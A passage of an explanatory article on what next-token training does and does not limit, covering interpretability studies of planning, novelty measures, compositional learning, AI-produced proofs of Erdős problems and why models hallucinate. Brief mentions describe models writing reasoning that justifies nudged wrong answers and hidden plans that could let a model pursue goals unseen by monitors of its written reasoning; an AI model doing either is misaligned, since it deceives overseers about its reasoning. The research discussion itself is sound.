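Couplets are a demanding test, and shorter plans may be more common. Of the models Hanna and Ameisen tested on "a" and "an", only those with 14 billion parameters or more reliably wrote "an" where it belonged, while the smallest always wrote "a". Small models sometimes failed even when they had worked out what came next. In a similar test of "is" and "are", they computed how many animals were left but wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

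In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When the researchers multiplied them by five in cases the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. The same changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because a model can produce the more common article without planning.

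Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning for "there is 1 dog left". They argue that the network is much less likely to treat this phrase as a single long word, which is a possible objection to the "an accountant" example. For the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, however, the models had few planning features and changing them had little effect, so a model may plan for one kind of agreement but not another.

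Maar and colleagues report a lower size limit. When they steered answers from "eye" towards "heart", "an" became less common and "a" more common before the noun appeared. This kind of shift occurred in all 23 models. However, they kept only questions that small models could usually answer. They also measured a change in proportions, so a small model could show the shift and still often choose the wrong article.

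Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, using 60 simple programming problems that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In some of the unclear cases, a later token was already in the prompt, and in others the intervention produced nonsense.

One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was already active, although the "1" came eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, omitting the instruction to sort by the second element, and the program failed its test.

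Another of their examples is less convincing. The problem was to compute a tetrahedral number, and they traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. If the prompt had the usual wording, "find the n-th tetrahedral number", then "find" came before the words specifying which number to compute. The feature affected the answer, but it can hardly have been a plan for this formula. In both examples the feature was also in the network's first layer, where little processing has taken place, so even the "1" may come from a general association between sorting and that digit.

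The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version improvised but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. The base version often planned too, but for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, for example, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign. The minus sign led to a wrong formula, and suppressing its features produced the right one. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that pretraining has already made possible. The sample is small, and it favours the tuned version because it includes only problems which that version had solved.

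### Hidden plans and written plans

A reasoning model can also write a plan before it answers. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it might list some rhymes, choose "rabbit" and then write the second line. Maar and colleagues call a written plan like this explicit, and a plan that exists only in the network's activity implicit.

A written plan becomes part of the context, so the model can use it when generating any later token, even thousands of tokens further on. Writing a plan also allows the goal to be chosen at random. A standard model cannot randomly pick one of several endings without writing down its choice, but once the sampling program has picked the token "rabbit" for the plan, the rest of the answer can follow it. Weak hidden planning is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning model can't organise a long proof or program. Success at such a task is also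 poor evidence of a long hidden plan, because the model may have relied on a written one.

The text a model writes need not contain everything that guides its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and others, who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. Maar and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden planning, arguing that the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasoning. But the nudge remains in the prompt, where the model can read it again at every step, so the model could write such reasoning without having the answer in advance.

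Hanna and Ameisen studied hidden planning partly because it might let a model pursue a goal without revealing that goal to people who monitor its written reasoning. They observed little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3.

### How far ahead hidden plans reach

These experiments cover only short distances between a plan and the planned word. "Accountant" comes right after "an", and the "1" in the sorting program comes eight tokens after the comma. By Nainani and colleagues' count, Haiku's features for "rabbit" were active six tokens before the model predicted the word. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. The best evidence therefore shows planning no further than the end of one line of verse.

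Other researchers have decoded the topic of a coming paragraph from a model's activity at the paragraph break. This activity therefore contains information about the paragraph, but the experiment with animals in children's stories shows that such information may have little effect on what the model writes. To show that the model had planned the paragraph, researchers would have to change the activity at the break and find that the model both reached a different conclusion and built up to it differently.

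Rhymes and grammatical agreement also suit these methods unusually well, because researchers know in advance which later word to look for and roughly where it will appear. A plan for an argument could be worded in many ways, so a probe for a particular token eight positions ahead would miss it.

Larger models might plan further. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward and backward planning improved with size, though the largest model they traced had 14 billion parameters. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Llama 3.1 70B barely used the rhyme information at its line break, while the smaller Gemma-3 27B used it.

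## Whether models combine ideas in new ways

A model that picks its rhyme in advance may still write a line made of stock phrases. Some critics suspect that everything a model writes is like this, a rearrangement of what people have already written. Whether they are right depends on what has to be new:

- a string of words that doesn't occur in the training data
- a combination of known skills or ideas that the training data doesn't contain, known as composition
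- a result that nobody had before, such as the solution to an open problem in mathematics

A text can be new in one of these ways but not in the others. Words drawn at random from a dictionary make a new string but combine no ideas. A pupil who proves Pythagoras's theorem without having seen a proof combines ideas in a way that is new to her, although the result is more than 2,000 years old.

### How much model text repeats its sources

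Even a simple program can produce sentences that were not in its training text. Suppose a program is trained only on "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug", and picks each word based only on the previous one. It can produce "the cat sat on the rug". Every four-word sequence in that sentence appears in one of the two training sentences, but the five-word sequence "cat sat on the rug" appears in neither.

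Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) made the same kind of count in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* for Pythia, a family of base models trained on a public collection of 334 billion tokens. Each model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens, and the researchers searched the whole collection for matching runs of any length. They compared the results with those for Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the collection was complete.

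| Length of run | New in text by Pythia 12B | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model produced new pairs of tokens slightly more often than people did, but it also repeated long passages more often. Many of the repeated passages were software licences and standard lines of code, which programmers copy too. The human sample came from Reddit and scientific papers, so differences in the kind of text may explain part of the gap.

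When the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.5, which made the model favour probable tokens more strongly, only 71 per cent of ten-token runs were new. Larger models also copied more. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, repeated shorter runs on average than the human writers did. This hardly makes it more inventive than they were, because a poor model can produce new strings by choosing words badly.

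Ximing Lu and colleagues, in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), introduced a Creativity Index that measures how much of a text one can rebuild from snippets found on the web, counting near matches as well as exact ones. Texts that are easier to rebuild score lower. Professional authors scored 66 per cent higher on average than language models, and post-training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by about 30 per cent. These results give some support to the critics' view of chatbot prose. But the index measures wording, so a proof of an open problem would score badly if it used standard textbook phrases.

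### Too many combinations to memorise

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, proposed a test of composition that a model should not be able to pass from memory. The tester has a list of N skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular form of argument, and a list of T topics. The tester picks k of the skills and one topic at random, and asks the model for a short text on that topic that uses all k skills. The order of the skills doesn't matter, so

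number of tasks = T × [N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1)] ÷ [k × (k − 1) × … × 1]

With 1,000 skills and k = 5, each topic allows about 8.25 trillion combinations (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 ÷ 120), so 100 topics give about 825 trillion tasks.

Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, enough for 300 billion passages of 50 tokens each. If every passage showed a different set of five skills, the passages would cover less than 4 per cent of the 8.25 trillion possible combinations, even ignoring topic. A model that succeeded at most tasks drawn at random would therefore be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training text.

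The original test was smaller, with 101 skills and 100 topics, which gives about 7.9 billion possible tasks when each combines five skills (k = 5). GPT-4 did reasonably well at k = 5, while weaker chatbots of the time failed at tasks that combined fewer skills. Yu and colleagues took GPT-4's result as a sign that it went beyond the behaviour of a stochastic parrot.

That conclusion depends on the skills being rare as well as on the number of tasks, because 300 billion passages could in principle contain all 7.9 billion tasks many times over. Suppose each of the five skills occurs in one passage in 100, independently of the others, and the topic in one in 1,000. Then one passage in 10 trillion matches a given task, and the chance that the training text contains a match is about 3 per cent. But skills aren't independent. A political speech may use several rhetorical devices at once, which makes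 some combinations much more common than this calculation suggests.

Passages may also show more skills than assumed in the count. A passage that shows ten skills contains 252 sets of five, so 300 billion such passages could cover even the 8.25 trillion combinations in the larger example. There are more tasks than the text could cover only if the topic must match as well.

Another objection is that the task may require little real combination. A writer can put a metaphor in one sentence and a syllogism in the next without relating them. The test requires short texts, which makes this harder but not impossible. Language models, including GPT-4, also graded the texts, and a model might score writing like its own too highly. Skill-Mix is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could meet unfamiliar sets of requirements, but weaker evidence that it could join ideas that depend on each other.

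### Learning to combine skills through reward

Chained calculations test that dependence directly, because each step needs the result of the one before. Lifan Yuan and colleagues used them in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) to find out whether reinforcement learning teaches composition. Their model worked with operations on strings of letters. For example, if f deletes the first letter and g reverses the string, applying f to "stone" gives "tone", and applying g to that gives "enot". In the opposite order, the result is "nots".

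The researchers first taught a language model individual operations, then rewarded it for solving problems that combined them. It learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than those in its training. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task, for which the model had learned only the separate skills. When the researchers used the same data for next-token training instead, they found none of these gains.

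This result is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning is only reweighting, though the reweighting may have taken models from almost always failing at chains to regularly succeeding.

Rewarding models for separate skills does not seem to be enough to teach them to combine those skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, models trained by reinforcement learning often solved more than 69 per cent of problems on each of two skills, but in almost every pairing they failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills might not be enough for tasks that combine them, although training on combined tasks also improved the single skills. Neither result contradicts that of Yuan and colleagues, who rewarded the combination itself.

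*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflict. Its problems chained together two kinds of calculation in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. One model was first trained to imitate solutions to some two-part problems, and reinforcement learning then greatly improved its results on chains of three to five parts. Another model had learned the same calculations but had not been trained on any chains before reinforcement learning, which did not improve its results.

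One possible explanation is that the second model never completed a chain, so there was no success to reward. Yuan's model was an ordinary chatbot that had probably been trained on many step-by-step solutions, so it may have started with a weak tendency to chain steps. If so, imitation produces the first examples of composition, and reward makes composition reliable and extends it to longer chains.

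### Creative tasks that next-token training handles badly

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that next-token training limits this kind of creativity. They designed small tasks in which a network must keep producing something new. In one, it learns which children belong to which parents, then has to name two siblings followed by their parent. In another, it must list links that form a circle when rearranged. An answer counts as creative if it obeys the rules, differs from the other answers and doesn't repeat the training data.

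The sibling task is easiest if the network chooses a parent first, then picks two of its children. But during next-token training, both siblings are already in the context when the network predicts the parent. It can infer the parent from them, so it gets little practice in choosing a parent before it writes anything. Instead it tends to memorise pairs of siblings. Nagarajan and colleagues call next-token learning myopic and say that it "memorizes excessively".

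Networks trained to predict several tokens together gave more varied and original answers than networks trained to predict the next token, and so did diffusion models. One multi-token method, teacherless training, hides the earlier part of the correct answer, so the network has to work out the whole answer from the prompt.

The other remedy is to add random noise to the input. A standard model cannot choose a parent at random before it writes a token, so Nagarajan and colleagues supplied noise that the network can use to select an answer. This worked about as well as picking tokens at random from the output, and in some conditions better.

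These experiments support a limit on one training method, but not on everything people call a next-token predictor, since a network trained without a teacher still returns probabilities for tokens. The shortfall is also relative, because networks with ordinary training did produce some original answers. And the tasks require the network to make a choice without writing it down, whereas a reasoning model could write a parent's name in its notes and then look for two children.

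### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence on whether models can produce results that nobody had before, because no training text can contain the solution to an open problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected those he considered significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

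Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
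| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. A model with considerable ability could still score low here, because writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. For an earlier AI result, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

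By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

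Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because they contained errors, and Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. An earlier count, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), was 127 of the 372 problems, or about 34 per cent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

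A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. The Lean code may also differ from the written proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match its written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the result probably stands, but the paper is an unreliable guide to how the code reaches it.

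### Which part of the system found the proofs

Astra had a lot of help in Epoch's test. It could run programs, delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes, and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It could also submit a proof to Lean, read the errors, and try again.

Checking and repetition can turn a rare success into a likely one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

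P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a proof checker can discard the failures. But the checker only accepts or rejects what the model writes. A program that typed random symbols could use the same checker for centuries without proving anything interesting, so the model must supply candidates with a reasonable chance of being right.

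Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of Epoch's runs. If its chance of success had been 10 per cent per run, the probability of six successes in a row would have been one in a million, so picking one lucky run out of many doesn't explain this result. But each run lasted hours and included cycles of trying, checking and revising, so the model succeeded by using its tools over many steps rather than in a single pass through the network.

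OpenAI says its October results needed less elaborate searching. The model produced nearly every paper as a single agent answering a single prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI used a large swarm of agents for Navier–Stokes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Sutherland considers the single-agent claim unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

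In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that two publicly available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, had each proved one of OpenAI's August results in an ordinary chat. If this is true, that proof didn't require elaborate tools. But by then people knew that the statement was provable, so a prover would know to look for a proof rather than a counterexample.

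It is harder to tell how much pretraining and post-training each contributed, because OpenAI has not published a comparison for these results that gives a base model and its post-trained version the same problems and tools. Pretraining presumably supplied most of the mathematical knowledge. The experiments with chained operations make it plausible that post-training taught the models to use that knowledge in long arguments, but those experiments chained only a few string operations, a much simpler task than writing a 199-page proof in number theory.

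These systems write their proofs one token at a time, so the verified results refute the claim that a system with this output format or generation procedure cannot find anything new. The results don't show that training on prediction alone would be enough to produce them. They rule out a lookup table as a model of the internal procedure, since the solutions were not there to look up, but they don't identify the procedure the systems actually use.

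### How new the ideas are

Some of these new theorems came from old ideas. The most celebrated October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. It shows that the function has no zeros in a certain strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin sliver. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This is composition at a very high level, and the Lean proof makes the result unusually secure.

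Other results relied more on other people's work than OpenAI first acknowledged. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This affects both credit and how readers judge the model, because a step that looks inventive may have come from a paper they don't know. Still, finding the right paper and adapting its idea to a different problem is a form of combining ideas.

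In another case, according to Quanta Magazine, a model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques solved other important problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 October results with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could use once they understood them. Few people can have studied even a tenth of the manuscripts by the time he wrote this, so his claim is more an expectation than a finding.

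Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 per cent, and describe most of the others as general proofs. The distinction matters because a model can find a counterexample through a long search with little insight.

OpenAI has not said which of the roughly 3,600 other problems the model failed to solve. A list would let mathematicians check whether the model fails mainly on problems that need a method nobody has invented yet, or whether its failures resemble those of a human expert with too little time.

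## What the training objective does explain

Describing a language model as a next-token predictor helps predict which mistakes it will make. The description is less useful for setting a limit on what the model can do, which is how critics usually use it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed from biology the approach of predicting behavior from the problem being solved. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than related scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Someone who knew only what problem each bird has to solve could have guessed this result. Pretraining gives a language model the problem of predicting internet text. This describes the model at Marr's top level, and McCoy and colleagues worked out what habits the problem should produce.

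### Why probable answers come more easily

"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping around from Z to A. With a shift of 13, "come" becomes "pbzr". Every coded message has exactly one correct solution, however unlikely the sentence.

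A model that decodes a message has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one ranks highest. P(input | output) measures how well a candidate fits the coded message, and P(output) is the candidate's probability in ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong candidate has a fit of zero, so its probability in ordinary text doesn't matter. But a trained network seldom estimates anything as exactly zero, so a likelier sentence that almost fits can rank above a correct but unlikely one.

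One of the test sentences was "Well, if they don't code, so be it". Suppose an imperfect decoder gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 if the word is "code" and 0.01 if it is "come", and that "come" is 500 times as likely as "code" in this sentence. The odds of "code" against "come" are (0.9 ÷ 0.01) × (1 ÷ 500), or 0.18, so the decoder will usually write "come". If further training cuts the 0.01 to 0.0001 but leaves the bias towards "come" unchanged, the coded letters outweigh that bias. The odds rise to 18, and the decoder is right about 95 per cent of the time.

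McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem that the network has to solve. They don't claim that the network carries it out. The calculation doesn't depend on the order in which the tokens appear, so a diffusion model trained on the same text should show a similar bias.

### From GPT-4 to a reasoning model

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, by asking it to answer without writing out its reasoning. They varied either the probability of the correct answer or how common the task is on the internet. The counting figures come from Ku and colleagues.

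| Task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (answer is 30) | 17% (answer is 29) |
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (scrambled words) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence) | 53% (scrambled words) |
| Decode a shift cipher | 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Join one letter from each word | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
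| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |

In a cipher, shifting each letter by 2 places is no harder than shifting it by 3, but many texts about ciphers use 3 because Julius Caesar did. Sorting numbers is a useful check because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas they mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. Ignorance of spelling doesn't explain the failures on letters, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9 per cent of a sample of single-token words.

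The wrong answers also fit the Bayesian account. When the correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 changed the last word to "own". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it turned a sentence about a doctor of humanities into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". A model's answer depends more on which sentences are common when it gets less information from the coded letters.

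One result fits less well. GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 better than a shift of 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the web text the researchers sampled. They suspect that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents, which is plausible but hard to check because OpenAI hasn't published that text.

These numbers are out of date. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. The model did much better than the earlier ones, especially on rare tasks, and joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable sentences to 47 per cent for the least probable.

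o1 scored almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the words better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded sentences were unlikely, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens to join the second letters of words than to join the first letters, though it was about equally accurate on both.

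o1 dates from 2024, and a newer reasoning model might get almost everything in these tests right. If so, any remaining effect would show up only in harder tests or in the length of its reasoning.

### A puzzle that correct examples make harder

A different weakness comes from teacher forcing, the practice of always giving the network the correct earlier tokens during pretraining, whatever it predicted. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a puzzle in which those tokens reveal too much of the answer.

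Several paths lead out from a central point and never meet again. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The network has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example, there might be two paths, 7→3→9→4 and 7→1→8→2, and the prompt might be:

- links: 8→2, 7→3, 9→4, 1→8, 3→9, 7→1
- start at 7, finish at 2

The answer is 7, 1, 8, 2. The only real decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 1. The easy way to decide is to work backwards from the goal: 8 leads to 2, 1 leads to 8, and 7 leads to 1.

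Teacher forcing lets the network avoid learning this:

1. When the network has to predict 8, the correct tokens 7 and 1 are already in its context. It only needs to find the link that starts with 1. To predict 2, it finds the link that starts with 8. It learns this lookup quickly.
2. Once the lookup works, the loss on those tokens is close to zero, and they have nothing more to teach the network. Only the choice of the first step can still teach it to work backwards.
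3. To choose the first step, the network has to trace the whole path. A network that has learned most of the tracing still gets the first step wrong, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss.

If a path has five links and the network could try any of ten operations at each, there are 100,000 possible combinations. Training gives no sign that a combination with four correct operations is close. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that once a network has perfected the lookup, learning to choose the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is hard to learn for a similar reason, since misreading one digit reverses the answer.

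Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 examples until the networks fitted every one. On new puzzles of the same shape, the networks did no better than chance, so with five paths they were right about 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Results were similar for GPT-2, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and for Mamba, which is not a transformer.

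Even small networks trained from scratch could solve the puzzle when they had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. They were still trained on next-token prediction with teacher forcing, and only the order of the answer had changed, so the failure comes from a combination of the objective and the way the examples are written.

Teacherless training, which hides those correct tokens, also helped on some of the easier puzzles, though in most cases the networks then couldn't fit even their training examples. Later work found other remedies. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept teacher forcing but inserted parts of the later path into the training text as subgoals. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added a second objective, predicting the order in which later tokens will appear. Its network solved every test puzzle with five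 paths of length five, while networks trained to predict several tokens at once failed. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) presented a series of solutions that also showed standard transformers can solve the puzzle.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. An author may need to decide on a character's past before writing the opening conflict, but a network that has read about both can predict the resolution without learning how the author planned it. They expect such a network to write contrived endings, but they haven't tested this. The puzzle was designed to provoke the failure, and ordinary text gives a network more varied practice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, learned to plan some of its rhymes. A reasoning model could also avoid the difficulty by writing the path backwards in its notes, because this turns the hard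 decision into a series of lookups.

### Does one wrong token ruin a long answer?

In the path-finding puzzle, the network goes wrong at the first step because it never learned to choose. A better-known argument concerns small mistakes that accumulate while a model writes. Bachmann and Nagarajan credit it to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others. If each token is wrong with probability ε, then for an answer of n tokens

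P(no wrong tokens) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, only 37 per cent of 100-token answers would be free of errors. At 1,000 tokens, only about one in 23,000 would be. If language models worked this way, they could hardly ever write a correct long proof or program.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors may come in clusters. Suppose each answer is 100 tokens long, and one answer in 20 has 20 wrong tokens while the other 19 have none. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 95 per cent of the answers are correct.

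The formula also assumes that a wrong token can never be corrected. A standard model can't delete what it has written, but it can write a correction and continue from there. If it corrects 99 per cent of its mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1 in 100 tokens to 1 in 10,000, and about 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers end up correct. An agent that runs its code and receives the error messages has more opportunities to correct mistakes. Finally, the formula counts any departure from one correct text as an error, although most questions have many acceptable answers.

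Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this argument is about the generation procedure and assumes that the network predicts each token well. In that case, a program that checks the output and backtracks might correct the answer. They argue that no such program could recover a plan from a network that never learned to choose the right path. In their small puzzle, though, a checker would help, because a network that picks one of five paths at random will reach the goal after five tries on average. Retrying would become impractical if a task required many such choices in a row, since ten choices with five options each give almost 10 million combinations.

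Writing from left to right does cause some errors. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compared prompts that ask for the reasoning first with prompts that ask for the answer first. Standard models were much less accurate when the answer came first, because they had to generate it before the reasoning. Diffusion models largely kept their accuracy, because they tend to settle the least certain tokens last, and these usually include the answer. The study also found cases where this advantage weakened. Users of standard models can avoid the problem by asking for the reasoning first.

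Measurements of long tasks also count against the pessimistic conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists GPT-4's horizon as 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

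A defender of the formula can reply that ε has become smaller. If the risk of a fatal mistake were constant for each minute of human work, an increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours would mean the risk had fallen to about 1/274 of its earlier level. The formula can then fit the measurements, but it gives no reason to think that long tasks are out of reach. Its supporters would have to show that the error rate can't fall further or that models can't repair their mistakes. METR's tasks are mostly about software, where agents can often test their own work, so its results may not carry over to tasks where mistakes are harder to detect.

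### Why models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-token pretraining produces hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state as facts, but that they persist because of how developers grade models. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

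People who write down someone's birthday usually know it, so the training text is full of confidently stated dates. A base model that imitates this text will state dates about as often. The training text contains Einstein's birthday many times, but it may give the model no basis for choosing among 365 dates for an obscure person. Even then, a date is still the most likely kind of continuation.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Their test set consists half of valid statements and half of random errors. They turn the language model into a classifier by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then prove that

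error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

For birthdays, each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing how often its own text and real text exceed the probability threshold. If δ is zero and the model misclassifies 10 per cent of the test statements about birthdays, it must give a wrong date at least 19 per cent of the time.

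The training objective matters to the argument because it tends to push δ toward zero. If a model systematically gave such statements too much or too little probability, rescaling its probabilities would lower the loss. A base model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then model the text poorly and have a high loss.

The researchers also estimate how many errors to expect for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The estimate rests on an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that when many items in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many more. The exact theorem subtracts a margin for chance, so for a well-calibrated model it guarantees an error rate of at least 18 per cent after 100 million training examples,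 but only 8 per cent after a million.

The proof covers any system fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts the next token, so a diffusion model trained on the same birthdays would have the same problem. Kalai and colleagues think producing one word at a time matters no more in a model than in a human speaker.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as anything that could occur in the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version avoids this by letting researchers decide which statements count as errors.

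Base models therefore have a strong tendency to hallucinate, but not every system built from them has to. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions that are in its database, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants correct answers.

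Developers could use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the expected score from guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better.

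The survey of tests shows that their grading creates an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show how much the grading contributes to any particular chatbot's hallucinations.

### What later training changes

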